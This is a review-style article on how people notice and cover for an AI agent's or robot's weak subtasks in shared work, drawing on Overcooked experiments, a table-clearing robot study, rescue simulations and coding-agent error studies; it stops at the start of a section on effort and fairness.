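# How People Cover for an AI Agent's Weak Subtasks in Shared Work

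## What it means for a person to cover for an agent

When a person and an AI agent share a task, the person often does the parts that the agent does badly. Usually nobody assigns those parts. The person notices a part going wrong or not getting done and steps in, and after a few repetitions this becomes how the two divide the work. Most of what researchers know about this comes from cooperative games, experiments with robots, and shared digital workspaces, and much of it comes from a single cooking game, Overcooked.

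In a fictional round of that game, a player has an AI agent for a partner. The agent carries onions to the pots quickly and without mistakes, but when a soup has finished cooking, it walks past and fetches another onion. Soon two soups are ready. The player, who had also been fetching onions, picks up a dish and delivers both, one after the other. By the end of the round, the player is delivering every soup while the agent keeps the pots full, and the score comes out fine. Although this round is fictional, the game and the type of agent are real.

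### The game and its artificial players

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the research version of Overcooked by reducing the commercial video game to onions, dishes and soups. Two cooks move around a small grid. Between them, they must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players the full 20 points, regardless of who did the work. At each timestep, a player can move one square, stand still, or interact with the object in front of them to pick up, put down or serve. Each round in their experiments lasted 400 timesteps.

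The game divides easily into subtasks. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) divides it at each use of the interact button, which gives subtasks such as picking up an onion, placing it in a pot, taking a dish and serving the soup. A weak subtask is a separable part of the work that the agent does slowly, wrongly or not at all. Some researchers create weak subtasks on purpose. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a version of the game with chopping, in which one artificial partner cannot pick up vegetables, another cannot cut or deliver, and another cannot handle plates or deliver. The weaknesses of ordinary trained agents are less clear-cut and mostly come from how the agents learned.

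Many of these agents learned by self-play, practicing with copies of themselves that followed exactly the habits they had come to rely on. Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why this reliance matters more in cooperation than in competition. An opponent's mistake helps the agent in a competitive game, but in a cooperative one, an agent that counts on its partner for the best joint outcome, worth 8 points, may pick a branch where the partner's mistake leaves both of them with 1.

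Their paper also contains the real case most like the soup episode. In Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. The agent would therefore wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was off filling the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues label these observations speculative, so the case illustrates what can go wrong without establishing how often it happens.

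Designers of zero-shot coordination agents try to fix the problem by training an agent to work with partners it has never met. During training, they typically pair it with varied artificial partners, some skilled and some barely trained.

With either method, the agent has usually stopped learning by the time a person plays with it. Its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into what it does next, stays the same however the round goes. The person can still change, so much of the adapting falls to them. In Coordination Ring, a kitchen that players circle, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep colliding with people until the person gave way. In Cramped Room, the agents would take only one particular path to the serving area, and people learned to keep clear of it.

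An agent with a fixed policy can still adapt to its partner. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent that keeps a running memory of the round, and they could roughly estimate the partner's skill from that memory. In one situation, the agent tended to use the nearest pot when its artificial partner was well trained. When the partner was poorly trained, it tended to take its onion to the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Here the agent was covering for its partner. Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others, and they rated it highest for adapting to them. How much a person has to adjust therefore depends on the agent.

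People also start out knowing little about the agent. Participants in *CooT* (2025) read instructions that covered the controls, the cooking and the rule that two players cannot stand on the same square. They knew the agents only by hat color, so they had to discover any weakness during the game.

### What counts as compensation

Compensation, or covering for the agent, means that a person changes what they do because the agent performs part of the shared task badly. The change is much easier to observe than the reason for it. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance* (2025) compared human-AI teams with all-human teams and measured significantly more control actions by people in the human-AI teams. The paper suggests that the extra actions were an attempt to make up for perceived shortcomings in the AI teammate. This is an inference, since people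 might also make more control actions simply because they were tense.

Psychologists who study human teams have a related concept, "backing-up behavior". Following earlier work by Porter and others, *Harmful Help* (Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2008) defines it as discretionary effort that helps a teammate reach the goals of their role. *Mutual Support*, part of the evidence base for the TeamSTEPPS teamwork training program, adds that it must be apparent that the teammate is failing. Covering for an agent fits this definition only loosely, because the cooks in Overcooked have no roles to fail in, and a player who delivers the agent's soups may do it just for the points rather than to help the agent.

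*Social loafing and social compensation* (Williams and Karau, 1991) tested the "social compensation" hypothesis, which holds that people work harder in a group than alone when the task matters to them and they expect their co-workers to do it badly. The hypothesis concerns the amount of effort, whereas covering for an agent can mean either more effort or the same effort spent on different things, as when the player in the opening episode gives up onions for deliveries.

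Some authors use "compensation" more broadly still. *The art of compensation* (2022) presents a mathematical model of groups that mix AI agents with members who adapt their behavior to their gains. The adaptive members contribute more when the agents contribute little and the risk of collective failure is high, and they contribute less when the agents already do enough. The authors count both responses as compensation, but only the first is covering for a weak partner.

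A person can cover for an agent in at least four ways:

- They can do the weak subtask themselves, which is a takeover. The player delivers every soup because the agent never does.
- They can prepare the ground so that the agent succeeds. A person who finds that a robot cannot lift a full bottle might hand it the half-empty ones.
- They can prevent damage or repair it. In a version of Overcooked with tomatoes, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) documents an agent that ruins a person's plan to cook tomato soup, and a player who guards the pot or starts a fresh soup is compensating for that.
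- They can steer the agent towards what it does well. A player whose agent uses only the top pot leaves that pot to the agent and works the bottom one.

These four categories overlap. Someone who keeps out of the agent's path in Cramped Room prevents a collision and also helps the agent do the one thing it does smoothly. Takeover is the easiest to recognize in a game log, since the log records who delivered which soup. Steering is probably the hardest. Carroll and colleagues suspected that steering mattered in their user study, where agents trained with a model of human play had a smaller advantage than in simulation. They guessed that real people "figure out how to get the agent to perform well", which their simulated humans could not do, but they did not test this guess.

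### Three things that resemble it

In delegation, a person decides who does what. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), which sorts published studies into types of team, describes a group of six studies in which the human is the designated leader. In the cooking tasks, the human tells the AI which parts of the cooking to do. A person who keeps the deliveries from the start isn't covering for the AI. It becomes compensation when the AI is given the deliveries and does them badly, and the person takes them back.

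Supervision is also easy to confuse with covering, because a supervisor watches for the agent's mistakes. The same typology describes a search-and-rescue simulation in which an AI flies a drone to look for hostages and the human can decide whether it flies fully autonomously. A human who watches the drone is supervising, while one who takes the controls because the drone keeps missing a building is compensating. *When Does Teamwork Translate Into Improved Team Performance?* (Porter, Gogus and Yu, 2010) similarly distinguishes performance monitoring from backing up in human teams. Monitoring takes only attention, while backing up also takes action. Either can occur without the other, since people sometimes watch a teammate struggle and do nothing, and sometimes help a teammate who has little need of it.

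Covering for an agent is hardest to distinguish from a plain preference for a role, because the two can look exactly the same from the outside. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and therefore fetches only tomatoes. That player would do the same with any partner, good or bad.

The same ambiguity arises in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026). In that study, 23 people (after exclusions) each played 20 rounds of Overcooked with the same fixed self-play agent. Over those rounds, people made a growing share of the deliveries, while the team's performance did not measurably change. The agent was good at the game, delivering about 7.5 soups per round when paired with a copy of itself, and it could do most of the task alone. McDonald and Gonzalez think the shift reflects a preference,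 and that people apparently liked delivering soup more than putting onions in the pot. This seems more likely than people covering for a weak agent, because if the agent had been bad at delivering, one would expect the score to rise as people took over that job. To confirm this, an experimenter would need to vary only how well the agent delivers and see whether people's behavior changes in response.

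### Kitchens where one cook is enough

Whether a person can take over an agent's subtask depends on the task. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, define a task as having required cooperation if the team can solve it but no single member could solve it alone. If some member could, cooperation is optional. Deciding which case applies can be computationally intractable for large planning problems, but in a small kitchen it is easy to tell from the floor plan.

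In the kitchen named Forced Coordination, a counter separates the onions and dishes from the pots and serving area, so neither player can serve a soup alone. If the agent is on the pot side and won't deliver, the person cannot walk round and do it. They can only prepare the ground by passing onions and dishes across at the right moment. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that this is the only one of the five standard kitchens where an untrained partner blocks all reward. Zhang and Kambhampati have a similar example in which delivery trucks cannot leave their own cities, so if packages need to be moved within more than one city, each of those cities needs its own truck.

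In Counter Circuit, by contrast, the corridor runs in a loop around a central counter, and each player can reach everything. Cooperation is optional, but it can raise the score. A cook can carry each onion the long way round to the pot, which works with any partner but never earns a top score. Or one cook can lay onions on the counter for the other to pick up on the far side, which saves a lot of walking but fails if the other cook ignores them. A person here can take over one subtask, several, or the whole job while the agent stands idle.

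In other kitchens as well, one player may be able to do the job alone even though two do it better. The experiments in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) use kitchens where a high score requires collaboration. These include Forced Coordination, but also Asymmetric Advantages, where one cook could make soup alone.

### Score, contribution and workload

Judging what a person achieves by covering for an agent requires three quantities, which can change independently. The team score is the shared result, such as the number of soups delivered. The agent's own contribution is what the agent adds to that result. The person's workload is the physical and mental effort the task demands of them, which researchers measure by counting the person's actions, timing how long they are busy, or asking them.

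A team's score is easy to read, but each partner's contribution to it is much harder to measure. One approach is to ask what the person would have scored alone. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) does this in a study with 25 people, comparing the scores of human-agent pairs with the average score of a single human player. Carroll and colleagues used a similar yardstick when they cleaned their recordings of human pairs, discarding games that scored roughly below what one person could get unaided. For Counter Circuit, the cutoff was 180 points, or nine soups, in games of about 1,200 timesteps. If a human-agent pair delivers nine soups in that time, the agent may have contributed nothing. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Who is Helping Whom?* that people may compensate for an idle or unresponsive agent and so hide its deficiencies behind a high team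 score.

Counting who did what is another approach, and it can give a different answer. The agent in the opening episode filled the pots, and without it the player would have had to fetch every onion as well, but a count of deliveries would give it no credit. An agent's contribution can also be negative, if it blocks the corridor so often that the person would score higher alone.

Workload is also a separate matter. The player in the opening episode swapped one job for another and may be no busier than before. If the agent were idle in Counter Circuit, the same player would also have to fetch the onions and deliver the soups, but might still reach the same score by hurrying.

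## How people discover what the agent does badly

In the fictional round of Overcooked, the player had no particular reason to doubt that the agent would deliver soups until it left two standing. People usually start covering for an agent this way. They have some expectation of what it can do, see it fail, and then change what they do themselves. They may also miss the failure, or notice it and change the wrong thing.

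### What people expect at the start

People tend to expect a lot of an AI partner. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many another person or an AI system had. The third of participants who never learned the true scores credited the AI with 3.0 more correct answers per set than themselves, but another person with only 0.8 more.

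The other participants saw the true scores after every set. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly, and never reached the true scores. They noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they underestimated the differences. With the less accurate AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first few sets, including math and video games, where their first guesses had already been too low. At the end, their estimates for each topic were still clustered around the AI's overall average.

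This matters for shared work because people need to know which part the agent does badly in order to take it over. Someone who concludes only that the agent is worse than they thought may take over too much, or the wrong part. However, Kelly and colleagues asked participants only for estimates, so their study cannot show what people would have done. Participants also saw only totals, whereas someone in a shared kitchen watches the agent fail.

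### A robot that cannot lift a full bottle

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how a person learns from such a failure, and a test of the model with a real robot. A person and the robot clear a table together three times in a row. The person puts two cups into a blue bin, and can also move the bins or empty the water bottles. The robot can put two bottles into a red bin or do nothing.

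The robot has two weaknesses that the person does not know about. It has no information about where a green bin is, so as it moves toward a bottle it may push that bin into the blue one and knock the blue one off the table, along with the cups. It also cannot lift the far bottle while it is full, because that would take more torque (turning force) than its motors can produce. If it tries, its software aborts and the robot stops.

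The payoff is the number of objects in the bins at the end of the round:

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person clears cups and moves bin | Person clears cups, moves bin and empties bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A round with a failed lift scores 0. The highest score, 4, requires the person to cover for both of the robot's weaknesses by preparing the ground, while the robot does all the lifting.

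In the model, the task is a game in which the robot moves first and both players receive the same payoff. The robot's program contains the true payoff table. The person has a table in mind that may be wrong, and they *best-respond* to it, meaning that if the robot plays row *i*, they pick the column with the largest entry in row *i* of their own table. Both players then receive the payoff that the true table gives for that row and column.

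At the start, the person believes that clearing the cups is enough, because nothing has given them a reason to move a bin or empty a bottle. After each round, they have some probability, which Nikolaidis and colleagues set at 0.9, of learning the true payoffs of the row the robot just played. They learn nothing about the other rows. So a person who has seen the blue bin fall will move it the next time the robot reaches for the nearest bottle, but still doesn't know that the far bottle is too heavy. They learn nothing when the robot is idle, and they remember what they have already learned.

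Suppose the robot goes for both bottles every time. In the first round the person only clears the cups, the lift fails, and the pair scores 0. By the second round the person has learned what to do with probability 0.9, so the expected score is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. By the third they have had two chances to learn, which raises the probability to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 and the expected score to 3.96. The same calculation for three other plans gives these expected scores:

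| Robot's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bottles every time | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Nearest bottle every time | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Idle every time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Nearest bottle once, then both | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The plan with the worst first round has the best total. The failed lift earns the pair 2 points fewer than idling would, but afterwards the person probably knows how the pair can score 4 points in a round. The failure has to come early enough for the person to use that lesson. In a two-round game, idling would score highest, with 4 points against 3.8 for the nearest bottle and 3.6 for both, because only one round would remain after the failure. The last plan in the table does worst because the person spends the first round learning about the bin and still has to learn about the bottle in the second.

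Nikolaidis and colleagues prove a similar general result for when the robot can tell whether the person has learned. Once the person knows some of the rows, the robot's best plan is to play the most rewarding of those until the end, because any unknown row worth trying later would have been worth more earlier, with more rounds left to benefit. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that follows such a plan as teaching the person, even by failing on purpose. Its designers must choose whether to let it do so.

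### Sixty people at the table

In the experiment, 60 people from a university campus each cleared the table three times with the robot. With some people, the robot followed the model's recommended plan. With the rest, it followed a plan based on the assumption that a person who learns anything learns the whole table at once. Under that assumption, the best plan is to go for the nearest bottle first and then for both, with an expected total of 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. If people instead learn one row at a time, the same plan has an expected total of only 4.6.

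The pairs whose robot allowed for row-by-row learning scored 42% more over the three rounds when the robot had to infer from people's actions whether they had learned. They scored 52% more when the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and typed the answer into the robot's program.

The second round explains the difference. In the version without questions, ten people had so far seen the robot reach only for the nearest bottle. When it then went for both, six of them had not worked out that the far bottle was too heavy, and they left it full. Four emptied it, but two said they did so because there was enough time. Three of the eleven people in the comparison group gave the same reason for emptying the bottle in the first round, before the robot had failed at anything, even though they appeared to be covering for a weakness.

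After seeing the lift fail once, eight of the eleven people (73%) made the right response in the next round, fewer than the 90% the model assumed. Everyone had learned by the third round. The group was small, and some of the eight might have emptied the bottle even without seeing the lift fail. The experiment therefore supports the idea of row-by-row learning much better than it supports any particular learning rate. Nikolaidis and colleagues expect the rate to vary with the task and the population, and perhaps with the robot's action.

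They also ran simulations with randomly generated payoff tables. The row-by-row plan still did better across a wide range of game lengths, but its advantage shrank in long games because people eventually learn everything that matters. They programmed the simulated people to learn one row at a time, so these runs are not evidence of whether real people do.

### How far one failure carries

Some evidence suggests that people also revise their view of how well an agent would do tasks they have not seen it attempt. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, showed 32 people a household robot that either succeeded or failed at two similar tasks, such as picking up objects. Before and after, participants rated how far they trusted the robot with three other tasks. Trust changed most for tasks of the same kind, but also changed somewhat for tasks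 of a different kind, such as finding the way across a room. The pattern was similar for a simulated self-driving car. One participant who had watched the robot fail distrusted it with a new task because it was "highly similar to the last two failed tasks".

The assumption that people learn only about the action they just saw is therefore, strictly speaking, false. This is still compatible with the behavior of the six people who left the bottle full. A robot knocks over a bin because it doesn't account for an obstacle, but it fails to lift a bottle because it is too weak, so a person has little reason to infer one failure from the other. Even if they had trusted the robot less, they would not have known from this to empty the bottle. To help an agent in advance, a person has to know what would help, and that knowledge probably carries over to other actions less easily than doubt does.

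### Damage control and other patterns

The table-clearing experiment had a right response fixed in advance. In two other studies, the researchers watched what people did and sorted it into patterns afterwards.

van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021), in *Becoming Team Members*, recruited 24 people to rescue an earthquake victim in a computer simulation, and analyzed the data of 22. Each person played eight runs with a virtual robot, five on an easier level and three on a harder one. The robot could carry and break large rocks, while the person could carry only small ones. But the person could see how the pile would fall. The robot could not foresee this, so when it pulled out a rock, another might land on the victim.

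This robot kept learning, unlike the fixed agents in much of the Overcooked research. It had three preset ways of working, and it mostly tried them one after another over the first three runs before favoring whichever had gone best. A participant who had figured out the robot in the first run therefore faced different behavior in the second. People's ratings of how fluently they and the robot worked together dropped after the first run and recovered in the fourth, and van Zoelen and colleagues think the changes in the robot's behavior probably caused this. An agent that is still experimenting may be harder to cover for than one that is consistently bad at the same thing.

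The researchers identified 23 patterns in the videos, notes and interviews. Eighteen are sudden adaptations, such as when someone gains insight into what their partner can do. The other five are stable situations, which people kept up between adaptations. One of these is "damage control", in which a person acts to prevent their partner from causing harm. Its classification as stable suggests that protecting the victim from the robot became a regular part of the work for some people.

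The researchers sorted 21 participants by their behavior over the whole experiment. Eight showed no sign of adapting to the robot. They either concentrated on their own work or kept switching between approaches, though they may still have noticed the robot's weakness and decided to get on with their own job. Six learned to alternate between acting and waiting for the robot. The other seven steered it, for example by waiting on top of a rock until the robot came to pick it up or break it.

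In the other study, *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2021), 18 people each crossed a field four times with a physical robot on a leash. Each person-robot pair started a round with 60 points, lost one every second, and gained 10 for each virtual object they picked up. Only the robot had the objects' locations, and only the person could judge the route and the distance to the goal. The robot followed when the person pulled the leash tight, and mostly kept to a set route or headed for the nearest object when it was slack.

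Two of the resulting patterns are forms of compensation. In "actively making up for the robot's limitations", a person expects a limitation to hold the pair back and acts to prevent that. Because the person acts on an expectation, the failure need not happen again, or at all. In "executing the robot's task", the person does the robot's job, which looks like a takeover.

One such episode shows how a person can learn the wrong lesson from a failure. In the fourth round, participant 5 was heading for the goal when the robot drove over their feet. The participant immediately took over the robot's task and began exploring the field for objects. The robot had moved clumsily, but it had not searched badly, and only the robot could find objects. The takeover therefore also went against comparative advantage (being relatively better at one subtask than one's partner is). Participant 14 also took over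 a search that the robot had not done badly, looking for objects near the end of a round when the robot had already collected them all.

Observations like these are good evidence of what people did and what happened just before, but much weaker evidence of why they did it. In the leash study, the researchers inferred people's intentions from their movements and used the interviews when the movements were unclear, so "making up for the robot's limitations" is partly the researchers' interpretation. A second coder agreed closely with the first, but coded only 5.6% of the video and used simpler codes for leading and following, from which the researchers later derived the patterns. An operator also steered the robot by hand in view of the participants, some of whom may have been adapting to the operator.

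Neither study included a comparison robot without the weakness, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage control came from what people had learned about the robot and how much from ordinary caution around a buried victim. We also can't infer from these patterns how common compensation is in other tasks.

### Failures that people miss or misread

The failed lift in the table-clearing experiment was very easy to learn from. The robot stopped in full view. The experimenter told participants that it had failed, passed on the error message about torque, and briefly explained how torque depends on distance and force. The robot would also fail again whenever it tried to lift the full bottle.

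Agents that write software often fail without such signs. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an error that the automatic checks caught, and one with a silent error that they missed. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. This work is closer to supervision than to clearing a table together, but here too a person has to find the agent's fault before repairing it.

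Participants found and fixed the silent error in 28% of the first-round tasks and 51% of the second-round ones. Between the rounds, they saw how their first solutions had fared and what they had missed. This feedback, along with practice, may explain part of the improvement. When participants missed an error, they seldom suspected it, and they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases with a valid rating. In terms of the table-clearing model, they had no failed round to learn from, because as far as they knew the round had gone well.

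A failure that someone noticed can still be hard for a researcher to find later. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) classifies a failure in a conversation as visible if the user noticed and reacted to it, for instance by correcting the AI or repeating the request, and as invisible if the user did not catch it or react. In shared work, a person may spot a failure and fix it without leaving any trace in the conversation, and the transcript will then look much as if they had noticed nothing.

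People also stop looking for errors when failures are rare. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught a silent error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct solution in between. The drop remained significant after an adjustment for difficulty, but its size is uncertain because those 11 tasks came from only six people and the tasks differed a lot in difficulty. Over the whole experiment, people were no better at catching silent errors after a visible failure than before one.

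In the table-clearing model, by contrast, people never forget what they learn. The two findings may concern different kinds of learning. The programmers became more alert for a while after learning that the agent could be wrong, whereas the people at the table learned a specific fact about a bottle. Remembering such a fact is probably easier than staying alert.

People also seem to react mildly to a change in how often an agent fails. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid therefore fell by 6 cents between one error and five,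 while the value of a chance to use the tool would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25, if its error rate had stayed the same.

Bids did not differ significantly between errors on the simplest diagrams and errors on the most complex ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that how clearly people can see the pattern in the errors may matter more, but they did not vary this. Their suggestion is plausible for shared work too. Someone who knows that an agent fails on one subtask can take over that subtask. If the agent fails one time in ten with no pattern, someone who takes over permanently does nine jobs the agent would have done well for every one it would have failed.

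Finally, a person may see a failure clearly and still not understand it. Without the message about torque, people at the table would have seen only a robot that stopped moving. They might have blamed its grip, its software or their own position, and each of these guesses suggests a different remedy. Showing people a failure is less useful when fewer of them understand it. With the payoffs above, going for both bottles every time is no longer the best of the four plans once the learning probability falls below about 0.63. The robot then does better to stay idle. At the observed 73%, going for both bottles would still score highest, but only by 6.63 points to 6.31 for the nearest bottle.

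An explanation from the robot may help, though perhaps not equally with every failure. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), people and a robot filled a shelf together. The robot explained its failures and how to resolve them, either with a handover or by having the person complete the task. Whether the pair resolved a failure depended on both the type of failure and the level of explanation.

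Blame is especially hard to assign when both partners contribute to every action. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied 21 players in a form of chess where one partner names the type of piece and the other chooses the move. On each turn, the player took one of the two jobs and left the other to an AI that makes human-like mistakes. If the AI names the bishop and a bad bishop move follows, either partner may be at fault. In interviews, players said they chose a job partly based on how capable they thought the AI was, but also on how hard each job was and whether they wanted to direct the game. Yet their moves were weaker, on average, after they changed jobs. Players may have misjudged what the AI was bad at, or they may have switched more often in difficult positions.

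## How roles settle without discussion

Once a person has noticed that an agent never delivers, the pair still needs a stable division of the work. In the fictional round, the player could deliver every soup and leave the onions to the agent, or keep fetching onions and deliver only when two soups are waiting. Several divisions may score about equally well, and partners who can't talk can't propose one. Each workable division is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither partner can do better by changing only their own part, but when several score the same, game theory doesn't determine which one a pair will reach.

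### Searching for a unicorn

Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone (2021), in *Self-organized division of cognitive labor*, used a game to study this problem. Forty-five pairs of students played it for 60 rounds at separate computers, without knowing who their partners were. In each round, the pair saw a grid of 64 tiles, with an even chance that a unicorn was hidden under one of them. Both players uncovered tiles at the same time and then guessed whether there was a unicorn. Each player gained 32 points for a correct guess, lost 64 for a wrong one, and lost another point for every tile that both had uncovered.

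Partners therefore do better if they search different parts of the grid and trust each other about the rest. Players could see each other's guesses, but they could see a tile their partner had uncovered only if they had uncovered it too. The grid had to be fairly large because, in a trial run with 16 tiles, players were happy to uncover everything themselves despite the penalty.

Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone measured how well a pair had divided the grid by taking the number of tiles that at least one player had uncovered, subtracting the number that both had uncovered, and dividing by 64. The score is 0 if both players search everything and 1 if they search complementary halves. The average rose from 0.36 in the first round to 0.74 in the last, and 26 of the 45 pairs (58%) reached an efficient division. None of these pairs settled before round 11, and most settled around round 20.

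Although there are 2<sup>64</sup> ways to divide the grid, the stable and successful divisions took only four forms: left and right, top and bottom, inside and outside, and everything and nothing. In the last form, one player uncovers all 64 tiles and the other uncovers none. Both still earn the full 32 points, as they would with an equal split, because uncovering a tile loses no points unless the partner uncovers it too. Since the score doesn't distinguish an equal split from one player doing all the work, fairness has to be measured separately. *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* scores a pair's fairness by how evenly the two players took turns getting the higher payoff.

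### Who stays and who moves

Roles settle partly through a habit known as "win-stay, lose-shift". After a round worth 29 points or more, players uncovered nearly the same tiles again 79% of the time. They did so only 16% of the time after 16 to 28 points, and 25% of the time after a lower score.

This habit alone can't explain how pairs divided the grid, because two partners who both move after every bad round may overlap again somewhere else. After a round with a lot of overlap, pairs divided the grid best when one player kept their tiles and the other changed. Players tended to keep their tiles when these already resembled one of the recognizable regions, such as the left half. Their partner could often guess that region from the overlapping tiles and move to the other half.

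Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone turned this into a model. A player chooses among the eight recognizable regions and a random scatter of tiles, and the probability of choosing an option is its attractiveness divided by the total attractiveness of all nine. The attractiveness of a region has three parts:

- a standing bias, which is small for every region (the biases add up to 1, and about 0.88 of that belongs to the random scatter)
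- a bonus of 40 if the player has just searched this region and scored more than about 15 points
- a bonus of 0.5 if the region closely resembles what the player has just searched, or if the overlapping tiles closely resemble the opposite region.

Suppose both players search the left half and correctly report no unicorn. They overlap on 32 tiles, so each scores 32 − 32 = 0 and gets no bonus for winning. Both halves get the bonus of 0.5, the left because the players have just searched it and the right because the overlap looks like the left half. Total attractiveness is now 2, so each player has roughly a 0.5 / 2 = 25% chance of staying and the same chance of moving to the right half. The probability that one stays while the other moves is 2 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about one in eight. If so, both score 32, the large bonus applies, and each player has about a 40.5 / 41.5 = 98% chance of choosing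 the same half again, so in the model a pair finds a division partly by luck and then usually keeps it.

The model fitted the data better than two simpler ones, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Its exact parameter values deserve less confidence, because when the researchers simulated players with known parameters and tried to recover them, the full model did worse than the simpler ones. Real pairs also spent more time half-coordinated than simulated pairs did.

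An agent with a fixed policy does not change it to suit its partner, so there is no risk that both partners adjust to each other at once. But the policy does not always determine the person's role, because many agents respond to the state of the kitchen, fetching an onion when the pot has room and a dish when the soup is ready. A person working with such an agent can often take either job, and may choose by preference.

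### Twenty rounds with the same agent

This may be what happened in the Overcooked study by McDonald and Gonzalez, where people made a growing share of the deliveries while the score stayed flat. They played in Cramped Room, where both cooks can reach everything and share a single pot. Another 36 people played the same number of rounds in human pairs and improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the people with the agent were probably learning too, but that the agent was so capable that their progress hardly showed in the score. The human pairs had to work out a strategy from scratch. The comparison is loose, since McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups separately and meant the study as a demonstration of their software.

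The drift towards deliveries could still be compensation, since the study did not establish how well the agent delivered. The agent's training did not discourage delivering, as it earned a reward of 1 for each delivery, compared with 0.3 for putting soup in a dish and 0.1 for putting an onion in the pot. But it might still have delivered badly around people, for instance by getting stuck behind them. The flat score counts against this but doesn't rule it out, because someone who delivered waiting soups but fetched fewer onions could have left the total unchanged.

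Other explanations besides a liking for delivery are possible. People who get faster with the controls will reach a finished soup before the agent more often, whatever they think of the agent or the job. The bonus of 3 cents per dish may also have drawn their attention to deliveries. Some may not have known their partner was an AI. They sat through a simulated waiting room before the game, and afterwards they answered a questionnaire about whether they thought they had played with a human or an AI.

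### Liking a role and wanting a share

Other experiments show more directly what people want from a partner. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) let 116 people adjust an agent before a round of Overcooked. They could encourage it to deliver dishes, discourage it, or leave the setting neutral, and they could do the same for putting onions in pots. Each person played in two of the five standard kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with this adjustable agent, three with an agent whose settings they could see but not change, and three with an agent whose settings were hidden. They then chose one of the three agents for a tenth round.

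In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, people who chose the adjustable agent tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value a predictable partner, because an agent with one job is easier to anticipate. But people could hardly have known which settings scored best after only three rounds with the controls, so the result is better evidence that they like a clear division of jobs than that they knowingly gave up points for it.

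In Counter Circuit, one of the two popular settings had the agent fill pots but not deliver, leaving deliveries to the person. This is consistent with people liking to deliver, but the other popular setting encouraged the agent to do both jobs. In Forced Coordination, with the agent on the pot side, the vast majority of people encouraged it to do everything, giving up whatever jobs they liked because the floor plan required it.

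People may also want a fair share of the work, whichever job they do. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a game in which a person and an agent catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. The screen shows each player's score and the team's. The researchers built five agents, had each participant play with two, and asked which they preferred. The analysis covers 287 people.

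One agent maximized its own catch and ignored which target the person was heading for. It scored the most points of any agent, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful. When targets were scarce, people's favorite was an agent that went for the least valuable targets and left the best ones to the person. They chose it 67% of the time. The gap between the person's score and the agent's predicted people's choices, but neither score did on its own. People preferred agents whose score was close to their own, which economists call inequality aversion, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it.

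If players in Cramped Room had the same motive, they may have taken over deliveries because the agent was so good that it left them little to do. In a game log, this would look the same as covering for an agent that delivers badly. But Mayer and colleagues recorded which agent people preferred, not whether people changed their own role to even out the scores. Players in Cramped Room also saw only a shared score, so they would have had to judge their own contribution by eye.

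### Effort, time and fairness between people

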